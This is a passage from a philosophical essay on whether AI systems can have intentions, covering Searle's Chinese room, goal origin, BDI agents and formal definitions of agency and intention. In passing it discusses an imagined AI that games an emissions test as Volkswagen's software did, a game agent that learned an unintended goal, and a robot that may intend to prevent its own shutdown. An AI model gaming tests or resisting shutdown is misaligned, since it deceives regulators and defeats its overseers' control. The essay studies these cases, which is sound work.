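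The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies two claims behind Searle's story: that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, is not enough for semantics, or meaning, and that brains cause minds. Shaffer (2009) quotes a 1992 version of the argument, in which Searle says that programs are purely formal, whereas minds have contents of their own, so a program cannot by itself constitute a mind. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a kind of machine, but he thought that an artificial thinker would need the brain's causal powers as well as the right program.

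The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese, just as a brain can although none of its neurons does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that our intuitions about the room are reliable at the scale of a language model. They estimate how much arithmetic GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, does to summarise a short essay. Text of about 2,000 words and word-pieces requires some 350 trillion operations. A person who needed ten seconds for each one and worked 40 hours a week would take around 500 million years to finish. The man we imagine leafing through a rule book is therefore doing something very unlike what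 these models do.

This is a good reason to distrust the picture, but a long calculation may involve no more understanding than a short one. The thought experiment shows that correct answers alone don't prove understanding, but it does not prove that no program could produce understanding, because the man's ignorance may not show that the system he is running lacks understanding. Searle can say that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding and have no such knowledge about programs. That difference in evidence leaves open what a program can do.

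### Whether an intention has to be conscious

By 2010 Searle was stating the conclusion of his Chinese room argument in terms of consciousness and intentionality. A 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that the original argument does not directly support this shift. The man in the room is conscious throughout but does not know Chinese. So even if the argument shows that handling symbols is not enough for meaning, Searle needs something else to show that meaning requires consciousness.

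Searle had a separate argument for this. Whenever we want or believe something, we think of it in a particular way. Someone can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H<sub>2</sub>O, if she has never heard of hydrogen. Her behaviour may be the same under either description, since she reaches for the same glass. Searle thought that only her conscious point of view makes it a desire for water rather than for H<sub>2</sub>O. He accepted that many beliefs and desires are unconscious at a given moment, but held that they must be the kind of state that could become conscious.

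The example is less decisive than it looks, because the two desires lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. If we offered her a bottle labelled "H<sub>2</sub>O", she might refuse it and go on looking for water. A machine could also store "water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O" separately, and learn only later that they name the same thing. Searle would answer that no amount of such evidence fully determines how she thinks of the water. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that consciousness determines what the evidence leaves open.

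There is also a positive argument that a system could act on reasons without being conscious. Barandiaran and Almendros present it fairly, although they reject the idea that language models are agents. For example, you might take an umbrella because you have read that it will rain and know that umbrellas keep people dry. For functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, drawing this inference from representations of the world is what matters, and language models can draw it. A model's inability to see the rain is no objection, because you only read about it too. Davidson's account of action doesn't mention consciousness.

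Functionalism is disputed, so this does not settle the question, but it does show that anyone who makes consciousness a condition of intention has to argue for that condition. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, more cautiously note that AI agents "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed". They infer that such systems seem to lack the basic features of genuine agency, and prefer to speak of their autonomy. But not knowing that a system has mental states does not show that it lacks them. At most, it is a reason not to assume that AI agents have intentions.

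### Where a machine's goals come from

Rehak objects that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. This objection is about where a machine's goals come from, and it would apply even to a conscious machine. He also points out that manufacturers and operators modify a system if it does not serve their purposes, which he takes as further evidence that it is a tool. Like Timaite and Castelle, he worries that calling such systems agents distracts from the organisations responsible for them.

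The fact that others can change a system's goal doesn't show that the goal was never its own. If a drug removes a smoker's craving for cigarettes, the craving was still hers before she took it.

People did not choose their most basic purposes either, since evolution gave us hunger, fear and the wish to protect our children. Dennett illustrated this with a story in which you have your body frozen in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century. To keep the capsule safe, you build a robot that carries it around, finds energy and avoids danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot still only borrows its purposes from you. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe living bodies as machines that preserve genes. By the same reasoning, we would only be borrowing our purposes from our genes, even though genes have no purposes of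 their own.

Searle's answer was that natural selection does not want anything, so we could not have borrowed our purposes from it, whereas engineers do want things. This difference is real, but the objection still fails. If a process without purposes can produce creatures with purposes of their own, then a purpose can be ours even though something else produced it. It would also be strange if a robot assembled by chance had goals of its own but an identical robot assembled by an engineer did not.

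Developers choose a system's training data and a rule for scoring its behaviour, and the training process adjusts the system until it scores well. Because they do not write its goals into it line by line, it can learn a goal they did not intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, although they had meant it to collect the coin.

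If the program had a goal, it did not borrow it from anyone, since nobody involved wanted a program that ignored the coin. A critic may reply that the program only behaved as if it had a goal. That may be true, but the objection no longer concerns where the goal came from.

### The Volkswagen software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, apply the view to a case of fraud. They recognise causal agency in both artefacts and people, but intentional agency only in people. An alarm clock and a friend may both alert you it is time to leave, but only the friend intends to. They regard it as metaphor when computer scientists attribute intentions to programs.

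In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars in America with a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test, the software switched on equipment that cleaned the exhaust. In normal driving it switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

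The software had more than causal agency by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's criteria, since it selected between two preset options according to circumstances. Johnson and Verdicchio have no level between causal and intentional agency, so they class it with the alarm clock. This does not affect their main point that the software had no intention of deceiving anyone.

They add a third notion, triadic agency, for what people and artefacts do together. It has three parts:

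- **The user** wants to achieve a goal and delegates the task. At Volkswagen this was top management, which wanted cars that performed well and passed the test. "User" here means whoever commissions the artefact, not the driver.
- **The designer** creates an artefact to achieve the goal. These were the engineers.
- **The artefact** supplies the effects needed to achieve it. This was the defeat device.

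The managers, the engineers and the software were all essential to the fraud. The managers blamed the engineers, who had allegedly realised that the engines would not pass without costly improvements and had been afraid to say so. But the managers had set both goals and created a company in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. The possibility of building the software also helped shape what the engineers intended, so the software did more than carry out a finished plan.

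Johnson and Verdicchio hold that agency belongs to all three parts but responsibility only to the people. They explain responsibility by its effect on people, who behave more carefully when they expect to answer for the results. On this view, we should assign responsibility to those who can make harm less likely.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI invents the same trick. They argue that the AI can be neither malicious nor negligent, because both require intentional agency. In their view, investigators should look at an earlier triad, in which managers commissioned the AI and software engineers built it. They should ask whether the managers wanted a system that solved problems regardless of whether the solutions were legal, and whether the engineers failed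 to ask if it would have to obey the law. Even if an AI one day took over all three roles, Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the history back until they found people who had delegated something.

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, agree that only people are responsible, but they think it misleading to use "agency" for people, software and the two combined. They prefer a word such as "factor" or "cause" for what the software contributes. They also point out that if a trained system harms someone, those responsible could include the developers of the algorithm, the engineers, the data scientists, the managers and the users, as well as people who supplied the training data, often without knowing it. A triad is a useful start for an investigation, but "the designer" may be hundreds of people in different organisations.

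I find Johnson and Verdicchio's account of responsibility more convincing than their account of intentions, which rests on an "ontological chasm" between computational artefacts and sentient beings. They say that AI is computational and intentions are not. They concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the opposing view that a computational state could be a mental state, but reply that its supporters have not shown that machines can have intentions like ours. This is a reason to leave the question open, but they treat it as settled when they analyse the imagined case.

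The conclusion that people are responsible for what an AI does doesn't depend on whether the AI has intentions. An employer may be responsible for what an employee does on purpose, so managers could be responsible for an AI's fraud even if the AI intended it. The fact that we ought to blame people therefore doesn't show that the AI has no intentions.

Intentions are also not enough for responsibility on this account. If the purpose of responsibility is to change behaviour, there is little point in holding a system responsible unless it can respond to that. A small child may hit her brother on purpose, but we do not treat her as an adult offender. An AI that reliably became more careful because it expected to answer for its mistakes would give Johnson and Verdicchio a reason to hold it responsible, though they could still insist that people remain responsible too.

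### Actions that people perform in a fixed way

Collins and Kusch object that machines can imitate only some human actions. They distinguish behaviour, which is observable bodily movement, from action, which is intended behaviour. People carry out some actions, such as dialling a number on a keypad, in the same way every time. Collins and Kusch call these mimeomorphic, and hold that a machine can imitate them by reproducing the movements. They hold that machines cannot reproduce polymorphic actions, in which the right movements depend on what the situation means to the people in it. For example, we may greet a friend with a nod or a hug, and a nod may also mean "yes".

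Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object that this conclusion is already contained in the premise that "Machines can merely behave." They also argue that the choice between following a fixed procedure and understanding meaning is too rigid, because it leaves no room for contingent agency.

If Collins and Kusch mean that machines can reproduce only what people do in a fixed way, their claim is false. In 2002 one could still defend it by pointing out that computers played chess well but were poor at open conversation. In 2026 that defence no longer works, because language models converse on almost any subject, explain jokes and take context into account when they translate. They can write a letter of condolence to a colleague and a very different one to a close friend. None of this consists of repeating a fixed sequence of movements or words.

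Collins and Kusch's supporters can fall back on the claim that a model reproduces the condolence letter but not the act of offering condolences, since it isn't sorry. They can add that it writes so well because it learned from millions of letters by people who were sorry. Both points may be correct. But no performance, however flexible, could now count against the first, so it has become a claim about intentions and must be supported by one of the other arguments. We can no longer use the distinction between fixed and flexible actions to determine which ones a machine can reproduce.

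### A stake in one's own existence

A different tradition connects agency with life. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed definitions from robotics and biology and found a common core, in which a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They argue that a genuine agent must meet three conditions.

The first is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own parts and the membrane around them. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who described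 an organism's identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent must be the source of what it does, though it doesn't have to supply all the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and we still want to say that the bird is flying somewhere. But a patient whom a nurse turns over in bed isn't acting, even if the movement does him good.

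Normativity, the third condition, means that things must go well or badly for the agent by its own standards. The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of how it keeps itself alive, not because a biologist says so. Barandiaran and Almendros extend this to people, whose norms are not only biological. We are also networks of habits that we maintain by acting on them. Their examples include a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly because he sees himself as a philosopher and wants to make a good contribution.

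They then apply the conditions to language models:

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model, according to Barandiaran and Almendros |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Produces its own parts and boundary | Fails: people build and maintain it |
| Normativity | Its survival determines what is good or bad for it | Fails: its developers set the standard in training, and nothing is at stake for it |
| Interactional asymmetry | Moves itself towards food | Meets it in part: a prompt sets it off, but its own output can redirect it |

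The first verdict bears on whether the model, the character or the conversation has the goals. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is, because the hardware runs the same way whatever it processes. If an agent has to draw its own boundary, our difficulty in drawing one for the system is evidence that there is no agent.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's other evidence is weaker. They argue that a model has no norms of its own because it never notices a mistake unless somebody prompts it. But models that reason at length now often correct themselves without a prompt from the user, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers build such checks into them. They can reply that the model is still applying a standard from its training. However, people also learn from others what counts as a mistake in arithmetic, and we do not conclude that they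 have no standards of their own.

A better point is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so its conversations don't change it, whereas people's habits grow stronger or weaker as they act on them. An agent that keeps notes between tasks partly overcomes this difference, and developers could build models that keep learning. The difference therefore depends on how models are designed, which can change.

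Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation described by the three conditions is not restricted to living organisms. The service robots that drove to a charging station in 2002 already helped to keep themselves running, but they could not make or repair their parts. A machine that could also make and repair its parts, and whose activities depended on its success in doing so, would come much closer to meeting the conditions.

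It is less clear why an intention should require any of this. A woman who knows she will die within days can intend to leave her house to her niece, though the plan does nothing to keep her alive. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she is still acting out of an identity she has spent her life maintaining. This explains why the plan matters to her, but whether she has it seems to depend on what she believes, what she wants and how these lead her to sign the will.

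The conditions also rank a bacterium above a system that can plan a journey across Europe. This ranking makes sense if agency means looking after oneself, and Barandiaran and Almendros say specifically that language models lack "autonomous" agency. But the conditions work less well as a test of intentional agency, because few people would say that a bacterium has beliefs about sugar or intends to reach it.

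### Machines that meet one requirement and fail another

The arguments from origin, consciousness and life are easy to run together, because adult human beings usually satisfy all three. Other cases do not:

| Case | Has goals that no maker chose | Is conscious | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, if it has goals | Probably not | Yes |
| AI agent in 2026 | Possibly some | Unknown | No |
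| Imagined robot that repairs and powers itself under a fixed program | No | No | Yes |
| Imagined conscious robot, built to enjoy cleaning | No | Yes | No |

Rehak's objection and the charge that machines only borrow human intentions concern the first requirement. Searle's account of desire concerns the second, as does Johnson and Verdicchio's contrast between artefacts and sentient beings. The Chinese room argument is mainly about meaning, and is relevant to consciousness only if meaning depends on consciousness.

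The cleaning robot is the hardest case for anyone who argues that a machine's intentions are borrowed because its goals came from people. Its makers chose all its goals, but if it were pleased by a clean floor and upset when someone spilled coffee there, we could hardly say that the wish for a clean floor really belonged to its makers.

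## The view that some machines possess intentional agency

Functionalists would credit the cleaning robot with a wish for a clean floor, even if it felt nothing, as long as one of its internal states functioned as a wish. That state would have to start the robot cleaning when the floor is dirty, make it try another route when a door is shut, and stop having these effects once the floor is clean. The robot would then have the wish whether or not anyone was observing it. By the 1990s, engineers were designing programs around states of this kind.

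### A BDI agent at work

The best-known design is the BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who describes such a program's state as consisting of "mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices, and commitments". Each component has an exact definition that only roughly matches the word's everyday meaning.

Suppose a BDI agent controls a hospital robot that has to take a blood sample from ward 4 to the laboratory. Its beliefs are stored entries about where it is, which corridors are clear and how much charge it has left. Its desires are the jobs staff have given it, and its intentions are the jobs and routes it has committed to.

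The program repeats a short cycle. It updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, lists what it could do next, commits to one option if it has no current intention, and carries out a small part of its intention. It then checks whether it has achieved the intention or can no longer achieve it. If neither is true, it keeps the intention and starts the cycle again.

| Cycle | New belief | What the program does |
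|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main corridor is clear | Commits to delivering the sample by the main corridor |
| 2 | Ward 6 wants clean linen | Adds the linen to its list of jobs and drives on |
| 3 | A bed is blocking the corridor | Drops the route, keeps the delivery, and commits to going through the courtyard |
| 4 | The laboratory has the sample | Drops the delivery as achieved and turns to the linen |

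In the second cycle, the robot has two desires but only one intention. A program that pursued whichever job scored highest at each moment might turn back for the linen, then turn again for the sample. Bratman argued that people form intentions partly to avoid this sort of dithering, and BDI designers took the idea from him. In the third cycle, the robot gives up the means but keeps the end. If the laboratory had closed for the night, the robot would have dropped the delivery too. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer add that a commitment to somebody else lasts until the program has met it or the other party releases the program from it.

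### What Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer concede

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish this program from a chess program that only seems to want to win. People apply intentional words to the chess program afterwards, whereas in a BDI agent those words define what the stored information means within the program. For example, if the program stores "the corridor is clear" as a belief, the robot plans a route through the corridor, but if it stores the same entry as a goal, the robot might ask a porter to move the bed.

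Such programs can also send each other messages about their states. If one robot reports that it intends to use the lift, another can store this and wait. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put "understand" in quotation marks, using it to mean that the second robot takes the message into account when working out its own behaviour.

They conclude that these programs actually possess ("tatsächlich besitzen") the capacity for intentional action, rather than merely having it ascribed to them by outside observers. They hold this at least in the sense that the programs use an intentional vocabulary to steer and communicate their behaviour, and interact with others on that basis. They add that this is true only within narrow areas that programmers have largely defined in advance.

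Even with these qualifications, the concession is considerable. The check at the end of each cycle works without anyone interpreting the robot, and the robot would keep its intention with nobody around. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ascription makes all action what it is, unless the programmer's choice of words counts as the ascription.

### Whether calling a variable a belief makes it one

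In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming procedures after mental abilities. If a programmer calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND", readers may assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood anything.

Suppose we rename the hospital robot's store of beliefs X and its store of intentions Y. The robot delivers the sample exactly as before, so the original names had no effect on its behavior. X still changes when the sensors detect a blocked corridor, the program still reads X for every job, and X and Y together still determine the route. X does much of what a belief does for us, whereas a variable called "belief" that the program only printed on a screen would do none of it.

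Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's criterion therefore needs a small correction. Internal states steer a machine's behavior, and an intentional vocabulary only describes those states, well or badly. Shoham was more careful, writing that the agent's state "is viewed as" consisting of mental components.

We still have to decide how many of a belief's roles a state must fill to count as a belief. A nurse who believes that a door is locked also expects a key to open it and knows that nobody can wander out. In the robot, the entry "door 12: locked" may do nothing except exclude a route. Davidson would have denied that this entry is a belief. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, explain his reasoning with the example of intending to pour a cup of coffee. Somebody who did not know that coffee is a liquid, or that liquids pour, could not have this intention, because it would have no content. On this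 view, nothing can have one belief without having a large set of others connected to it.

Strasser and Wilby reject this conclusion. Infants and animals take part in joint activities without such a set of beliefs. If Davidson were right, every child would have to go straight from having no intentions to having a whole system of them, but children seem to learn gradually. Strasser and Wilby propose that some artificial systems have "minimal agency": they follow rational patterns, but only within the domain people designed them for. I find this convincing as an argument against a sharp line, but it leaves open how few connections are enough, and any answer for the hospital robot will be somewhat arbitrary.

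Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish beliefs from desires more exactly. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief, but if I want milk in the fridge and there isn't any, I should go shopping. In their design, which comes from theoretical neurobiology, the machine's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to hidden facts about its surroundings, and it updates them as it observes more. Its desires are the probabilities it assigns in advance to the observations it prefers.

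One example is a machine in a T-shaped maze that can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or receive a shock. If it does not know where the cheese is, it has a reason to consult the cue first. A shock changes its estimate of where the cheese is, but it goes on preferring cheese. The numbers representing the estimate and those representing the preference therefore play different roles, and we could tell them apart even if nobody had named them.

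Wilson and colleagues also hold that such a machine is always rational given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from a mistaken belief or an unusual preference. This claim has content because observers can read the beliefs and preferences from the machine, rather than inventing them to suit the behaviour, as they can with Dennett's lectern. That depends on the machine's design, and a language model has no separate component from which observers could read its preferences.

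### Other accounts that do not rely on labels

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems, which try out actions and adjust themselves to get more of a numerical reward, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks that those that also use a model of their surroundings to search through the consequences of possible actions can act for reasons.

Two robots might both turn left at a junction, one because turning left earned it rewards in the past, and the other because it has calculated that the left-hand corridor leads to its destination, the laboratory. If the laboratory moves to the right-hand corridor and we update both robots' maps, the second robot can turn right at once, while the first has to learn by trial and error. Only the second robot's turn results from something like a belief about the laboratory combined with a goal.

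The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. This resembles Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, but they deliberately left out mental states. Acting for reasons is the closest of Dung's dimensions to intentional agency, and a system could score low on it while scoring high on the others.

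Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, also reaches a graded account, but by a different argument. He argues that the usual definitions are useless for comparing machines because they count either none or all of them as agents. Davidson's definition excludes every current system because, in Longin's opinion, their representations come from developers rather than emerging from the systems themselves. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues include every AI system because, he thinks, a program must be able to distinguish itself from its environment to interact with it, and a programmed goal "trivially" satisfies the condition about norms.

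Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions to language models and reached the opposite conclusion. I think they apply the conditions more faithfully, because Longin himself reports that an agent must generate its own norms, and a goal that a programmer wrote in is not obviously a norm the machine generated.

Between the two extremes, Longin places systems that can keep track of what others have noticed. Suppose a porter leaves a box on a shelf and a nurse moves it while he is away. A robot that has stored where the porter last encountered the box can predict that he will return to the shelf, even if it has no concept of belief. Psychologists developed the idea of this ability, called "minimal theory of mind", to explain how young children and apes manage such tasks. The ability comes in degrees, but following other people's beliefs is different from having beliefs of one's own.

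### A definition of agents, tested on a mouse

Computer scientists have tried to state the functionalist idea precisely enough to test by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would set a different price after learning that its customers cared more about price.

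The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability and otherwise on the left.

If the mouse heads right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It may reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its overall chance is therefore 70 percent. If it heads left, the chance is 30 percent. We can now change how the mouse's actions affect the world and work out what it should do:

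| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Cheese as at first, but the mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |

In the last case, the mouse does best by heading away from where the cheese probably is and letting the ice carry it back. A mouse that simply headed towards the cheese would choose wrongly. The mouse counts as an agent if it changes its choice in both cases, after enough trials to learn what has changed.

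A further experiment can show what the mouse's goal is. We change the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues use comparisons like this to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals, without assuming in advance that the system contains an agent.

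### Whether a thermostat passes

A thermostat responds to the temperature, so it just about has contingent agency. But if an electrician replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat does not respond to a change in what its own switch does, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

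This helps distinguish contingent agency from something closer to intentional agency, and the result does not depend on how anyone describes the machine.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass the test, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling device. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the program's parameters are fixed, it will usually not adapt to a change in the effects of its actions. The training process would have adapted, so on their account the agent is the training process, not the trained program. This gives some support to the view that machines derive their purposes from their makers, at least for simple machines. The view is less clearly true of a language model, which can adapt to what it reads even though its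 parameters are fixed.

The hospital robot passes for some changes and fails for others. If it stores what each lift button does and corrects the entry when it arrives at the wrong floor, it will cope when somebody rewires the lift. If the programmer hard-coded the buttons' effects, it will keep going to the wrong floor. Most machines will give similarly mixed results, so it makes sense to ask which changes a machine can adapt to, not just whether it can adapt.

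In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build such degrees into the definition. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat because only its designers have a model of the outcomes. A robotic gripper qualifies because it models how its grip moves an object and revises its grip after failures. They credit a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses, which puts it below the gripper on this point. That ranking is hard to accept when the language model is part of an AI agent that tries one plan, works out why it failed and chooses another. They also say that their definition covers freedom to choose means, not ends.

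### A definition of intention, tested on a fire

An agent's action usually has many effects, only some of which the agent intends. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) count an outcome as intended if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

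In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They give no figures, but we can supply some. Let the payment be worth 100 to Bob, the loss of the garage cost him 40, and his regret about the car cost him 5. Setting the fire is then worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55, and doing nothing is worth 0. To test an outcome, we guarantee it even if he does nothing:

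| What we guarantee | Setting the fire | Doing nothing | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 | |
| The insurance payment | 55 | 100 | Yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | 55 | −5 | No |
| The loss of the garage | 55 | 55 | Yes |

If Bob were sure of the payment, he would rather keep his garage, so the payment was his reason. If Alice's car were doomed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect. In the last row, lightning is about to destroy the garage, with the same consequences for the payment and the car. Bob could then do nothing and be equally well off. He therefore intended the loss of the garage as a means, although he would have preferred to keep it. By the same reasoning, a robot that must stay switched on to fetch coffee may intend to prevent people from switching it off.

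The definition needs refining for actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look generous and to pay less tax. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits even without donating, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends all of them. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because it belongs to no such set.

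This definition captures an agent's reasons for acting, but not everything we might blame the agent for. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it would not intend the passengers' deaths under this definition. Lawyers would say he intended them indirectly, because he knew they were almost certain, but Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intention.

Because we rarely know a machine's utilities, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. On this definition, a machine intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. The video-game program that ignored the coin kept running even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another version, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

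The thermostat is a harder case for the behavioural version. If we warm the room with a second heater, the thermostat switches the first one off as if it had been aiming for warmth, though it is only applying the same rule to a new reading. If the second heater were instead certain to warm the room in ten minutes, someone who knew this and wanted a warm room soon might leave the first heater off. The thermostat would switch it on because the room is still cold. I would say it fails, because it responds to the current temperature and ignores warmth that is guaranteed to come.

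Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of the definition agree for a system that always makes the best choice, whatever we change, and switches to a different choice only when it gains by doing so. Real machines don't meet these conditions, so the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it changed its behaviour once he no longer needed teaching.

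Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 had not recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not realising it is his uncle. Or perhaps GPT-4 knew all along, but naming the explosive made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. This problem will often arise with language models, because the usual way to guarantee them an outcome is to tell them about it.

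### How far the verdict depends on the modeller

We know that the pedestrian is the man's uncle, but he thinks of them as two people. To judge his intentions, we have to describe the situation as he understands it. Ward and colleagues accept that their test works only if the observer's causal model matches the agent's.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four properties and argue that we can establish none of them without first choosing a "reference frame", and that the choice is arbitrary:

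- **Boundary:** an engineer may count a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the rest as part of the environment.
- **Source of action:** whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the modeller includes.
- **Goal:** we can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. If we assume that every outcome is worth nothing to a system, any behaviour at all counts as optimal.
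- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule such as "heat below 20 degrees" is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

Kenton and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. If a modeller leaves a system's real goal out of the model, their method will label whatever leads directly to that goal as the goal instead. For example, if the model of the mouse omits the cheese, the method would identify being on the right as the mouse's goal.

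Even so, the choice of variables makes agency less a matter of ascription than the word "arbitrary" suggests. Once we have chosen the variables, we have to find out by experiment whether the mouse changes direction, and the result may surprise us. An installed thermostat will not compensate for a heater that cools, however we describe the thermostat. We can get a different verdict by including its designers, but then we are asking about a different system. Similarly, the speed of a passenger on a train depends on what we measure it against, but once we have specified that, the answer is not a matter of opinion. The comparison is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has worked out such rules for agency.

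The larger model of the mouse is also better than the smaller one. If we add the cheese to the smaller model and move it around, we discover that the mouse cared about the right-hand square only because the cheese was usually there. An even larger model might lead us to revise this conclusion too, so any statement about a machine's goals is provisional, but so are most scientific statements.

In other cases, both frames can be accurate. Many reinforcement learning systems have an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed model of such a system contains two agents: the actor tries to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent that tries to get the reward. They accept both models as accurate. Which one we use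 depends on what we want to know, so the agents we identify do depend partly on the observer. The same may apply to whether a goal belongs to a language model, to the character it plays or to one conversation.

Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain, which returns to Dennett's criterion. Ward, too, treats his tests of useful description and robust adaptation as equivalent. I would keep the two tests separate, because a system that is useful to describe in terms of goals may still not adapt.

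### Dispositions and representations

Ward distinguishes two views of what it would take for a machine to have beliefs and intentions. Dispositionalists think that whether it has them depends on how it is disposed to act in various circumstances. Representationalists also require certain internal representations. Kenton and colleagues' definition and the behavioural test for intention concern only dispositions. Block's lookup table would therefore satisfy both if it contained enough entries specifying what to do when actions have unusual effects.

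The other version of Ward and colleagues' definition is stricter, because it refers to the agent's own causal model and utilities. They cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that seems to connect an agent's behaviour to its causal model. If a system chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, we can work out a correct causal model of that environment from its choices. But we could do the same with Block's table, even though the machine only stores the information in the table's entries and never uses it to work anything out.

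Engineers must therefore look inside the machine to satisfy a representationalist. This is easy with a BDI agent because its programmers decided where to store each belief and how the program would use it. The developers of a language model made no such decisions, so they must first find out whether the model contains such states.

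## What leads people to ascribe intentions to machines

Most people who say that a chatbot wants to help them have never looked inside one. They judge by how it behaves, and perhaps also by what they have heard about it or would like it to be. We can learn something about the machine from these ascriptions if they depend mostly on its behaviour, but not if they depend mostly on the observer. Psychologists were studying both influences long before any machine could hold a conversation.

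### Triangles, a therapist and a computer tutor

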